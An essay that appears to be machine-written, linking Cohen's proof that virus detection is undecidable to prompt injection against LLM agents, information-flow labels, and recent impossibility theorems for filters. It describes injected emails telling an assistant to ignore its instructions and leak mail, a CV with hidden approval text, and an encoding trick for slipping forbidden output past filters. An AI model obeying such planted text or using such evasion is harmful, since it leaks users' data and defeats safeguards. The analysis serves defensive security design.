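# From Detecting Attacks to Restricting Information Flow: Cohen's Virus Argument and the Design of LLM Agents

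## Viruses, prompt injection and information flow: the basic ideas

An email assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, has to read messages from strangers and can usually send messages too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A user asks the assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In one of those emails, an attacker tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant's developers can try to recognise the malicious email and keep it out, or they can let the assistant read it and design the rest of the system so that the email can do no harm, whatever its wording.

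The same choice arose in the 1980s over computer viruses. In *Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1987) reported experiments with viruses on working machines, proved that no program can recognise every virus, and worked out what a system would have to restrict to stop viruses from spreading without having to recognise them. Designers of LLM assistants now reason similarly and borrow much of their vocabulary from the computer security of that period.

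### Viruses and detectors

Cohen defines a virus as a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. His simplest example, V, begins with the line 1234567. When V runs, it picks an executable file at random and checks the first line. If that line is 1234567, the file is already infected, and V picks another. Otherwise, V attaches itself to the front of the file. It then tests some condition, such as the date, and does its damage if the condition holds. Finally, V runs the program it was already attached to, so the user sees that program work as usual after a slight delay.

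A virus is defined by infection, which means inserting itself into other programs. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without doing this, so it is not a virus. A virus does not have to be harmful. Cohen sketches one that asks the user's permission and then compresses files to save disk space.

If user A's program carries a virus and user B runs the program, the virus can spread to B's files because it runs with B's rights. *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment*, Bishop's 1991 survey, identifies this as the central problem. An operating system cannot tell which actions a user intended, so malicious code can do anything the user is allowed to do. Cohen tested how a virus spreads on a Unix machine by planting one in a new graphics program and announcing the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks, he obtained all system rights in under an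 hour, deliberately without exploiting any bug.

A detector is a procedure for deciding whether a program, or for an LLM a piece of text, is an attack. It can err by flagging something harmless or by missing an attack. Cohen's toy detector for V refuses to run any file whose first line is 1234567. It would miss a version of V whose first line was 123456, and it would block a harmless file whose first line was 1234567. Cohen thought users might tolerate some errors of both kinds if the detector caught many viruses. He proved that no detector can avoid both kinds of error on every program.

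### The agent loop and prompt injection

An LLM agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, which are functions that read data or act on the world, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or sending a message. Costa and colleagues describe the loop as follows. The software gives the model a description of the tools and the conversation so far, which starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the output is a request, the software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. To send an email, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format, which ordinary code either carries out or refuses.

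On each pass the software turns the conversation into a single string, which the model processes as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email are all in that sequence. Special markers show where each message starts and whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), only these markers separate the messages, and the model processes the email in the same way as the user's request. Developers can train a model to respect the markers, but attackers have tricked models trained this way, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem.

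Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker puts instructions into content that the agent will read, and the model follows them even though the user didn't ask it to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

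Many writers call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never interacts with the model directly. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs as places where an attacker can plant the text. Such material is untrusted content, meaning text or images that an outsider could have written or altered. Agents read a lot of it. The web agents that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes range from systems that navigate whole sites to narrow tools that extract product data from shop listings, and all of them combine a developer's instructions with pages that somebody else wrote.

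An email may contain a planted instruction that the model ignores, so the presence of a prompt injection does not mean that the attack succeeded. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) emphasizes this distinction. A detector trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may respond to typical attack wording, so its verdict does not necessarily show whether the planted instruction controls what the model does next.

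### Confidentiality, integrity and two sets of rules

To make the email harmless without recognising it as an attack, a designer has to control where its information goes and what it can affect. Information flows from one place to another whenever the contents of the first can influence the second. Copying a file and summarising an email both cause information to flow.

Confidentiality concerns who can learn a piece of information, and integrity concerns who can change it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the example of a payroll system, where confidentiality stops employees from finding out the boss's salary and integrity stops them from changing their own. The attacker in the email case threatens both, because the planted line changes what the assistant does and a private message then leaves the mailbox.

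The best-known rules for confidentiality grew out of a model that Bell and LaPadula began at MITRE, an American research organisation, in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Every file and every running program has a security level. A program may not read a file above its level ("no reading up") or write to a file below it ("no writing down"). With two levels, Secret and Unclassified, an Unclassified program cannot read a Secret file, and a Secret program can read an Unclassified file but cannot write to it.

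The ban on writing down protects against software that nobody should have trusted. In an example of Sandhu's, Tom has a private file that he lets Dick read but not Harry. Harry gives Dick a text editor that works as expected but also secretly copies Tom's file to a place where Harry can read it. Software like this, with a useful function and a hidden one, is called a Trojan horse. Now suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearance, Harry does not, and Tom's file is Secret. If Dick runs the editor at the Secret level, it cannot write a copy that Harry could read, and if he runs it at the Unclassified level, it cannot read Tom's file. The rules stop this leak even if nobody discovers that the editor is a Trojan horse, though Sandhu adds that such a program might still signal to Harry indirectly, for instance through how much memory it uses.

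These rules do little to prevent corruption. An Unclassified program may write to a Secret file, so a virus can spread to higher security levels. In 1984 Cohen wrote a prototype virus for a Univac 1108 computer whose system enforced the Bell–LaPadula rules. It made its first infection after 18 hours of work at the machine, and in a demonstration it moved from one security level to a higher one. He stressed that the virus exploited no flaw in the system, since the rules allow programs to write to higher levels.

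Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, proposed rules for integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He called improper changes sabotage and distinguished direct sabotage, in which an attacker overwrites something, from indirect sabotage, in which the attacker supplies bad data or code that somebody else then uses. The strict Biba rules reverse the Bell–LaPadula ones, so a program may not read anything of lower integrity than its own or write to anything of higher integrity. Suppose there are two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, and a trusted military logistics program uses a trusted library routine to plan routes. An untrusted program cannot alter that routine, and the logistics program cannot load an untrusted routine in its place. Untrusted programs may still read and use the trusted routine, since this does it no harm.

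| | Bell–LaPadula (levels of secrecy) | Biba (levels of trust) |
|---|---|---|
| High program reads low data | allowed | forbidden |
| High program writes low data | forbidden | allowed |
| Low program reads high data | forbidden | allowed |
| Low program writes high data | allowed | forbidden |

Every row has one "forbidden", so a system that used a single level for both purposes would let nothing pass between high and low. Systems that need both protections usually give each item two separate levels.

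The strict Biba rules would not let a trusted assistant read a stranger's email. Biba also described a less strict policy, the low-water mark, under which a program may read anything but its integrity drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. An assistant under this policy could open the email, but from then on could change only untrusted things. MITRE's report describes the policy's "rather disagreeable behavior", in which a program can lose access to objects it needs to finish its job, and only restarting it restores that access.

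### Labels and how they combine

A label is a mark on a piece of data that records how far it can be trusted or who may read it. Programs constantly mix data from several sources, so a system that uses labels needs a rule for the mixture. The standard mathematics comes from 1976 and Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice, for this purpose, is a set of labels with an order that shows which way information may flow, such that any two labels have a join. The join of two labels is the lowest label to which information from both of them may flow. (Mathematicians also require a greatest lower bound for every pair, but labelling mixtures takes only the join.)

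The smallest useful case has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Trusted information may flow to places marked U, and untrusted information may not flow to places marked T, so T is below U. Writing ⊔ for the join:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ T = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. Confidentiality works the same way. With L for public and H for secret, L ⊔ H = H, so a summary of a public page and a secret memo is secret.

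Putting "untrusted" at the top reverses Biba's order, which placed high integrity there. Sandhu points out that the choice of direction has no significance, and with the integrity order reversed, permitted information flows upwards for both integrity and secrecy. A system can then give each item a pair of labels, one for integrity and one for secrecy, and join each part separately. Combining a trusted secret memo, (T, H), with an untrusted public web page, (U, L), gives (U, H), which is untrusted and secret.

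### Control flow and data flow

Labels describe data, but an agent also chooses actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use a small example to keep the two apart. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Before it reads the calendar, the model writes a plan with two lines:

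```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The control flow is which actions run and in what order. In this example, the software reads the calendar and then writes an email. The data flow is which values the software passes to those actions. The calendar's contents fill the blank, and the address comes from the user's request.

Suppose an outsider has planted instructions in a calendar entry. The outsider cannot add a third action to the plan or change the recipient, because the model chose both before it read the entry. The instructions can still change the body of the email, so John Doe may receive a false schedule. In the ordinary agent loop, the model chooses its second action after reading the calendar, so the planted text can influence the control flow too.

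### Received data that acts as instructions

In both viruses and prompt injections, something a person or program receives as data can end up acting as instructions. Cohen held that there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs, and that "information only has meaning in its interpretation". His example is an interpreter, which executes programs directly from their text. Someone edits a file as data, and the interpreter then runs it. David C similarly remarks that language models only predict the next token and have no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

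The problem is older than either, and Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces it to the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Parameterised queries similarly prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, because the database never treats the field's contents as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely, because a prompt has no equivalent boundary between commands and data.

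Prompt injections also differ from viruses in that most do not copy themselves, which a virus does by definition. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, attackers aim to run tools without authorisation, extract protected data, distort the agent's reasoning or output, and exhaust its resources. None of these aims requires the planted text to copy itself. The line in the email to the assistant succeeds once a single message has gone to the attacker, and in that respect it is more like Harry's text editor than like V.

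## What the undecidability proofs show about viruses and prompts

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Cohen proved that "is this program a virus?" is undecidable. Since 2023, several groups have published impossibility results for filters and other defences for language models. Some of these results reuse Cohen's kind of argument, others use quite different mathematics, and most rule out less than their papers' titles suggest.

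### The contradictory virus

Cohen began by supposing that a perfect detector exists. Call it D. It takes the text of any program and, after a finite time, returns "virus" if the program infects other programs and "clean" if it does not. An attacker with a copy of D could then write what Cohen called the contradictory virus, CV. In simplified form:

```
CV:
1   answer = D(the text of CV)
2   if answer is "clean":
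3       insert CV into another program
4       if the trigger condition holds, do damage
5   run the program that CV is attached to
```

Line 1 runs the detector D on CV itself, and line 2 makes CV do the opposite of what D predicts. If D returns "virus", CV skips lines 3 and 4 and never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D was wrong. If D returns "clean", CV goes on to line 3 and infects another program, so it is a virus and D was wrong again. A detector has to give an answer rather than run forever, and both answers are wrong, so no such D exists.

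Line 1 requires CV to have its own text available. It already has that text in some form, because a virus copies itself. More generally, the recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that programs can be written to use their own text. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states informally that one can construct a machine that reads and uses its own description. CV can also contain the detector D, because D is a program of finite length.

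Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem covers only the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning anything, so *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a version for the actions that a program performs as it runs. Someone who runs a harmful program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually see the harmful action, but no procedure can confirm every safe program as safe.

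CV does not necessarily get past the detector. If D returns "virus", CV is a harmless program and D has raised a false alarm. A detector that flagged every program would never miss a virus, but it would raise a great many false alarms, including the one about CV. So the detector's designer can still choose which kind of error to accept.

### Evolved copies and compilers

A detector might instead store a known virus and look for programs that do the same thing. Cohen's evolutionary virus makes this harder. It is V with a copying routine that inserts random statements, such as one that sets one variable equal to another, between V's own statements, so each copy looks different but still infects. The inserted code can be anything that terminates and does not overwrite the virus or its variables, so a single virus has a very large number of forms. Virus writers later did this in practice, and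 *Metamorphism* (Augusto, 2026) describes viruses that rewrite their own code into very dissimilar copies with the same function.

Cohen then showed that no algorithm can match up all such copies. Suppose D now takes two programs and returns "same" if they behave identically and "different" if they do not. A virus produces two kinds of copy, P1 and P2, that differ in one line. That line runs D(P1, P2) and, if the result is "same", prints 1 in P1 and 0 in P2, so the copies behave differently. If the result is "different", neither copy prints anything, so they behave identically.

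This is less of an obstacle to detection than CV is. P1 and P2 both infect other programs, whichever digit they print, and a virus scanner has to detect the infection without having to determine whether the digits match. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, an earlier version of the argument, remarks that such copies have equivalent viral effects and may differ slightly in side effects.

A detector could instead watch a program's behaviour and ignore its text. Cohen objected that viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs, so a behavioural detector would have to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. He gave the example of a compiler, which translates source code into executable programs. When a compiler compiles a new version of itself, it writes an altered copy of itself into another program, which makes it a virus by his definition. Most compilers can do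 this, but only on certain inputs. To tell whether a particular run will infect something, the detector would have to examine the input, which again means recognising a virus by its appearance.

The compiler argument is less rigorous than the proof about CV. A monitor can detect a program writing to an executable file as it happens, without predicting anything, but it cannot determine whether anyone wanted the write. A detector that matched Cohen's definition perfectly would flag a compiler doing its ordinary job, so a user still would not know what to block.

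Attackers can face the same difficulty as defenders. Cohen discusses a version of the C compiler, due to Ken Thompson, that recognises the source code of a system's login program, adds a backdoor for the compiler's author, and does the same to new versions of the compiler. As a countermeasure, he suggests writing a login program so different from the old one that the compiler cannot determine in the time available that the two are equivalent.

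### One detector, every program

Cohen noted that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, just as the check for 1234567 catches V, but that every detector misses some virus. Different detectors can get different programs wrong. A second detector could store the text of CV and classify it correctly, but it would have a contradictory virus of its own.

D must also handle programs of any length that may run for any amount of time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that if every program under examination halts within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, one can decide the question by running the programs. Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the question is decidable for a real machine, though computing the answer may take far too long.

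The proof does not depend on how D works, so it applies to a detector built on a language model as much as to one that compares first lines. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems that search for exploits and pass them to a program for checking. A better system finds exploits sooner, but it does not enable the checker to settle any additional questions.

In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), Chess and White strengthened Cohen's result by describing a single virus that no error-free algorithm detects. The virus contains a slot for a subroutine and puts a new random program into the slot each time it spreads. When a copy runs, it applies the program in the slot to its own text and spreads only if the answer is not "virus". For any detector, some possible descendant carries that detector in its slot and is therefore a contradictory virus for it.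 Cohen's remark that any particular virus can be caught by some detector therefore may not hold for a virus with unlimited forms. A detector that tolerates false alarms can still catch Chess and White's virus by flagging every program that contains its fixed parts, whatever is in the slot. The only false alarms would be programs that contain all the fixed parts but never spread, and users have no need for such programs.

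### Viruses of bounded length

Limiting the length of a virus makes detection decidable but not necessarily fast. In the early 2000s Diomidis Spinellis, of the Athens University of Economics and Business, proved that reliably identifying a mutating virus of bounded length is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

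Spinellis designed a virus that works through the possible choices of true or false for a formula's variables as it spreads. Each copy carries a replication function, a flag, and a counter. The flag starts as false and the counter starts at 0. To make the next copy, the function reads the counter's binary digits as values for the variables and evaluates the formula. If the formula is true, the function sets the flag to true, where it stays. The function also adds 1 to the counter. Spinellis works through the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", which has two variables and so four possible choices.

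| Counter in the current copy | x₁ | x₀ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the counter is at 4 and the flag is true. A detector given a program with these values must decide whether the program descends from the original virus, which it does exactly when the formula has a solution. A detector that always answered such questions quickly and correctly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Running the virus to find the answer is impractical for large formulas, since 100 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ generations.

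Spinellis also explains how a practical scanner avoids this difficulty. It can report any program with the right replication function, ignoring the flag and the counter, in time proportional to the program's length. It will wrongly report a program whose flag is true although its formula has no solution, which the virus could never have produced, but Spinellis expects that users would tolerate such a scanner. As with Chess and White's virus, the difficulty comes from requiring that the detector never raise a false alarm.

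### Filtering what a model tells its user

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply this kind of reasoning to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They consider a company that wants to stop its model from giving harmful material, such as malware, to users who ask for it. The company's filter lets through a set of permissible strings and replaces anything else with a refusal.

Language models read and write programs, and if the company wants to judge a program by what it does, Rice's theorem applies directly. Unless the company permits every behaviour or none, no algorithm can decide for every program description whether the program is permissible. This is a more general form of Cohen's result and has the same limits. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have bounded inputs and finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The theorem also covers only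 text that describes a program, which most emails and web pages do not.

Glukhov and colleagues' other theorem applies to strings of bounded length and relies on codes rather than programs. If a text explaining how to commit tax fraud is impermissible, an encrypted copy is also impermissible when the reader has the key. They therefore require that if a string is impermissible, so is any reversible encoding of it that the user knows how to decode. They also assume that the model can apply any encoding the user describes. Under these conditions, a filter without information about which codes the user knows must permit every output or none.

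Suppose there are only four possible outputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the company wants to forbid only 11. A user asks the model to swap 11 and 00 before answering and to leave 01 and 10 alone. When the model's answer is 11, the filter receives 00, and the user swaps it back to get the forbidden string. The filter cannot detect the swap, so it has to forbid 00 to be sure of blocking 11. The user could equally have swapped 11 with 01 or 10, so the filter has to forbid those strings too. The company must therefore either forbid every output or permit 11. The general proof works the same way, because for any permissible string and any impermissible one, some reversible code turns the impermissible string into the permissible one.

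A critic can object that an output need not be forbidden just because it might encode something harmful. Most people who ask for a soup recipe have not agreed on a code in which soup means ransomware, so a filter that judges by probability can let the recipe through, even though the theorem shows that it cannot be certain the recipe is harmless. The theorem also makes a strong assumption about the model. Glukhov and colleagues grant that this assumption may fail for existing models, which make mistakes in arithmetic, but they expect it to hold more often once a model can run code.

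The theorem concerns a malicious user who receives the output and can decode it. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the harm is often an action the agent takes. Glukhov and colleagues say the theorem does not cover input filters, so it does not show whether a filter can recognise the incoming malicious email. It does apply to a filter that checks outgoing messages for leaked secrets, because an attacker can inject an instruction to encode the mailbox before sending it, and can decode the message when it arrives.

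### Filtering prompts

One result about filtering inputs depends on computing time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which a sender can create quickly but others can solve only with a fairly long computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter, which does much less computation, does not, so the filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. It excludes filters that do as much computation as the model, on the grounds that a developer with such a filter might as well build a new model and use that instead. The theorem shows only that some model is vulnerable in this way, not that a model in use today would solve a puzzle in its prompt and then obey the solution.

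*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by Vassilev (2025) of the US standards institute NIST, makes the broader claim that for any set of guardrails, some adversarial prompts will evade them. Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that for any checker there is a truth it cannot verify. However, the unverifiable truth in his proof has the form "every algorithm that outputs this prompt is longer than n". This describes how far the prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without proving it. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", for example, forbids infinitely many prompts, and Vassilev's argument applies to it as much as to any other policy, yet a trivial program enforces it without error. His proof therefore does not show that some forbidden prompt will get through.

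### Continuous wrappers

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They give every prompt a score for how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They then prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
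- It preserves utility, so that safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- It is complete, so that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The proofs assume that the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece), that the score varies continuously, and that some prompts are safe and others unsafe. They are computer-checked in the language Lean.

For example, prompts might lie on a line from 0 to 1, with each prompt's score equal to its position and τ equal to 0.5. The wrapper has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. By continuity, it also has to leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold. In any connected space, the safe region has such an edge, and a continuous wrapper that leaves the region unchanged must also leave points on the edge unchanged.

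Bhatt and colleagues describe a wrapper that their theorem does not rule out. It leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and sends everything else to 0. It preserves utility and is complete, but it jumps at 0.5. A filter that replaces suspicious prompts with a fixed harmless message works like this. The paper lists hard blocklists and discrete classifiers among the defences outside its theorem, along with output filters, changes in training or architecture, and human review.

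Real prompts are also discrete strings of tokens, so continuity is an odd requirement. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues instead prove that a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. That is hardly a drawback, since such a filter is meant to replace many different attacks with one harmless message. They themselves say that this loss of information is how the defence works.

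The basic theorem guarantees only a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, and that prompt is harmless if the model's behaviour there is benign. A stronger theorem adds the condition G > ℓ(K + 1) and guarantees a whole region of prompts that stay unsafe after rewriting. Here G is how steeply the score rises at the edge of the safe region, ℓ is how fast the score changes along the wrapper's rewrites, and K is the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts. For Llama-3-8B and a hypothetical wrapper, Bhatt and colleagues estimate G at about 5, ℓ at about 1 and K at 1, which satisfies the condition (5 > 2). For GPT-5-Mini, the highest score they found equalled the threshold, so there was no unsafe region and the theorem did not apply.

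Their own calculations illustrate how much the continuity assumption matters. They mapped 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo by how indirectly each asks for unsafe content and how much it appeals to authority. Of these, 66 were unsafe. Discontinuous wrappers that could move a prompt one step on the map left 55 unsafe, those that could move it five steps left 3, and those that could move it eight steps left none. The prompts are a malicious user's requests, as in Glukhov and colleagues' setting, although the paper's subtitle refers to prompt injection.

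### Instructions and data in one representation

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, examine the model's internal workings instead. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and in the usual design the word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. The model then combines information from all positions to choose its next output. Pant and colleagues ask whether such a model can satisfy a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires the model to make the same control decisions after reading either of two untrusted texts that mean the same thing. Control decisions include whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. A model violates the property if, for example, it refuses a request in plain English but complies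 with the same request in an encoded form.

Pant and colleagues give three reasons for concluding that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee the property for every input. First, the model cannot always recover where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the representations of the two kinds of text never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. At a TV of 0.9, the best guess is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Second, untrusted text influences control decisions, since a model that ignored it could not summarise an email. Third, there are unlimited ways to write the same content, but training covers only finitely many.

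The first part depends on Pant and colleagues' assumption that the representations of instructions and data still overlap in the later layers, where the model has taken context into account. Raw embeddings certainly overlap, because instructions and data share words. For the later layers, Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, where a statistic for the distance between the two kinds of text rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last. But two sets of points can be close together by this measure without overlapping.

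The last step of the proof also has a gap. Training on finitely many texts does not guarantee correct behaviour on the others, but it does not follow, as the paper infers, that the behaviour must go wrong somewhere. A model might treat every version of a text alike even if nobody can prove that it does. The argument supports only the weaker claim that training alone does not guarantee correct behaviour, which is true of nearly anything a neural network learns.

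A critic can also argue that Semantic-Faithful Control is the wrong property to require. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, in whatever encoding, would satisfy it and be completely insecure. The property can also be violated without any attack succeeding, for example if a model handles a plain-text invoice correctly but refuses to process an encoded copy. The paper's more useful contribution is its list of designs that the theorem doesn't cover, including models that process instructions and data separately and systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

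### What the user asked for

The wrapper theorem assumes that each prompt has a score of its own. This is doubtful for prompt injection, because the same email can be an attack on one user and a normal request to another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, show this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a draft agreement. One version claims that company rules have already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. If the user asked only for a summary of pending legal emails, the assistant should not reply to either version. If the user asked it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts, it should reply to both. A detector that reads only the email cannot determine which request the user made. Two detectors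 made by Meta did little better than chance at telling the versions apart.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to actions. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. An attacker can lie about any of these things, for instance by writing in an email that the department head has approved a travel refund. The email contains no suspicious command, and the same sentence is legitimate when it is true.

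Another theorem concerns pairs of situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head approved a refund, so the agent should pay it. In the other, an attacker invented the approval. Because the agent can't distinguish the two, it pays with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate refund with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. For example, an agent that pays 30 per cent of the time carries out 30 per cent of such attacks and blocks 70 per cent of the legitimate refunds.

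The theorem covers every possible policy, including one that never tries to detect anything. An agent that never pays based on an email has p = 0, but it wrongly blocks every honest claim of this kind. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the agent would still lack the fact it needs. Cohen's detector has a different limit, since it has the whole program but no algorithm that always gets the answer right.

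A critic can deny that such pairs exist in a given system. If the agent can look up the approval in a trusted record, verify a digital signature or ask the user, the two situations no longer look the same to it and the theorem does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they have not proved that a pair exists in every deployment. They argue informally that attackers can always invent contexts that no available check covers, and the "always" in their title depends on that argument. The theorem also leaves out how often each situation occurs and how much harm each mistake does. Refusing an honest refund until someone confirms it may delay it by an afternoon, so a designer can accept a high rate of such mistakes.

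Whether a program is a virus also depends on the machine that runs it. According to Spinellis, Cohen later proved that any finite sequence of symbols is a virus for some machine. But once the machine is fixed, a program either can infect others or cannot, even if no algorithm can always determine which. Whether an email is an injection still depends on what the user asked the assistant to do, even when the model, the tools and every word of the message are fixed.

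## Limiting sharing, transitivity and generality: Cohen's account of containment

Cohen's paper considers how to prevent viruses from spreading before it considers how to detect them. Cohen asks what a system would have to forbid so that no virus could spread through it, and finds serious drawbacks in every answer. Only then does he turn to detecting and removing viruses, because prevention "may be infeasible if sharing is desired". His analysis of prevention does not rely on his proof that no program can recognise every virus.

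### How far a virus can reach

The analysis starts from three properties of ordinary multi-user computers. Sharing means that information can pass from one user to another, for example through a common directory or a bulletin board. Transitivity means that if information can pass from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cara, it can pass from Ann to Cara, because Ben can pass on what he received, knowingly or not. Generality of interpretation means that a recipient can run any information they receive as a program.

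Suppose Ann shares with Ben, Ben with Cara and Cara with Dan, and there are no other paths. Ann releases a virus in a game. Ben runs the game, and the virus copies itself into Ben's programs. Cara runs one of Ben's programs and Dan runs one of Cara's, so the virus reaches Dan although he and Ann have never exchanged anything. A virus that starts with Ben can reach Cara and Dan but not Ann, because nothing flows back to her.

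Mathematicians call this reach the transitive closure of sharing. Let S be the set of pairs (x, y) such that x can share with y directly. The closure of S is the smallest set that contains S and contains (x, z) whenever it contains (x, y) and (y, z). Here S = {(Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cara), (Cara, Dan)}, and the closure adds (Ann, Cara), (Ben, Dan) and (Ann, Dan). Cohen argues that the three properties together let a virus spread from its source x to every y for which (x, y) is in the closure. He excludes covert channels, including a person who reads something on one system and types it into another.

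Most real viruses spread far less than the closure allows. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) analysed incidents in a large population of personal computers and found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in any of them, partly because many spread too slowly to sustain an epidemic. The prevalence of those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which fits a model in which people exchange software mainly within a small circle.

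### The experiments of 1983 and 1984

*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes attacks on a VAX 11/750 computer running Unix that restricted none of the three properties. In November 1983, Cohen spent eight hours writing the virus, which he hid in a graphics program. His five attacks took under 30 minutes on average to gain all system rights, and the fastest took less than five. Each infection took under half a second, so users did not notice the delay. The virus also infected people who knew about the experiment. Cohen triggered every infection by hand and kept the code in separately encrypted segments so that it could not spread out of control.

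The administrators responded by banning further security experiments, including the tracing software that might have helped them follow a virus. Cohen and other programmers had prototypes for three more operating systems, each written in six to 30 hours, but after months of negotiation they could not get permission to try them.

Five attacks on one machine are weak evidence about other machines. In August 1984 Cohen got permission to record who was sharing with whom on a VAX Unix system, and he published figures for two systems. On one of them, a virus starting from a system account would have spread to 160 users on average, within about a minute of their logging in. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it would have spread to 24 users in about ten hours. On the other system, it would have spread to 22 and 5 users, respectively. The averages leave out users who took no part in sharing.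 The recording also missed some possible infections, so the real times would have been shorter.

A handful of users accounted for most of the sharing, and several of them surprised the main administrator. Administrators were also quick to try anything new on the bulletin board, using accounts that held commonly used system files. Cohen suggested that they use separate accounts for everyday work. He expected simple procedural changes to slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without reducing function. Such changes do not shrink the transitive closure, but they protect the few people through whom most of the sharing passes.

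Tom Duff repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 1987. As Bishop recounts, Duff put 48 infected programs on the busiest machine in a computing centre without breaking any security mechanism. Within eight days the virus had spread to 46 systems and infected 466 files, including at least one system program on every machine.

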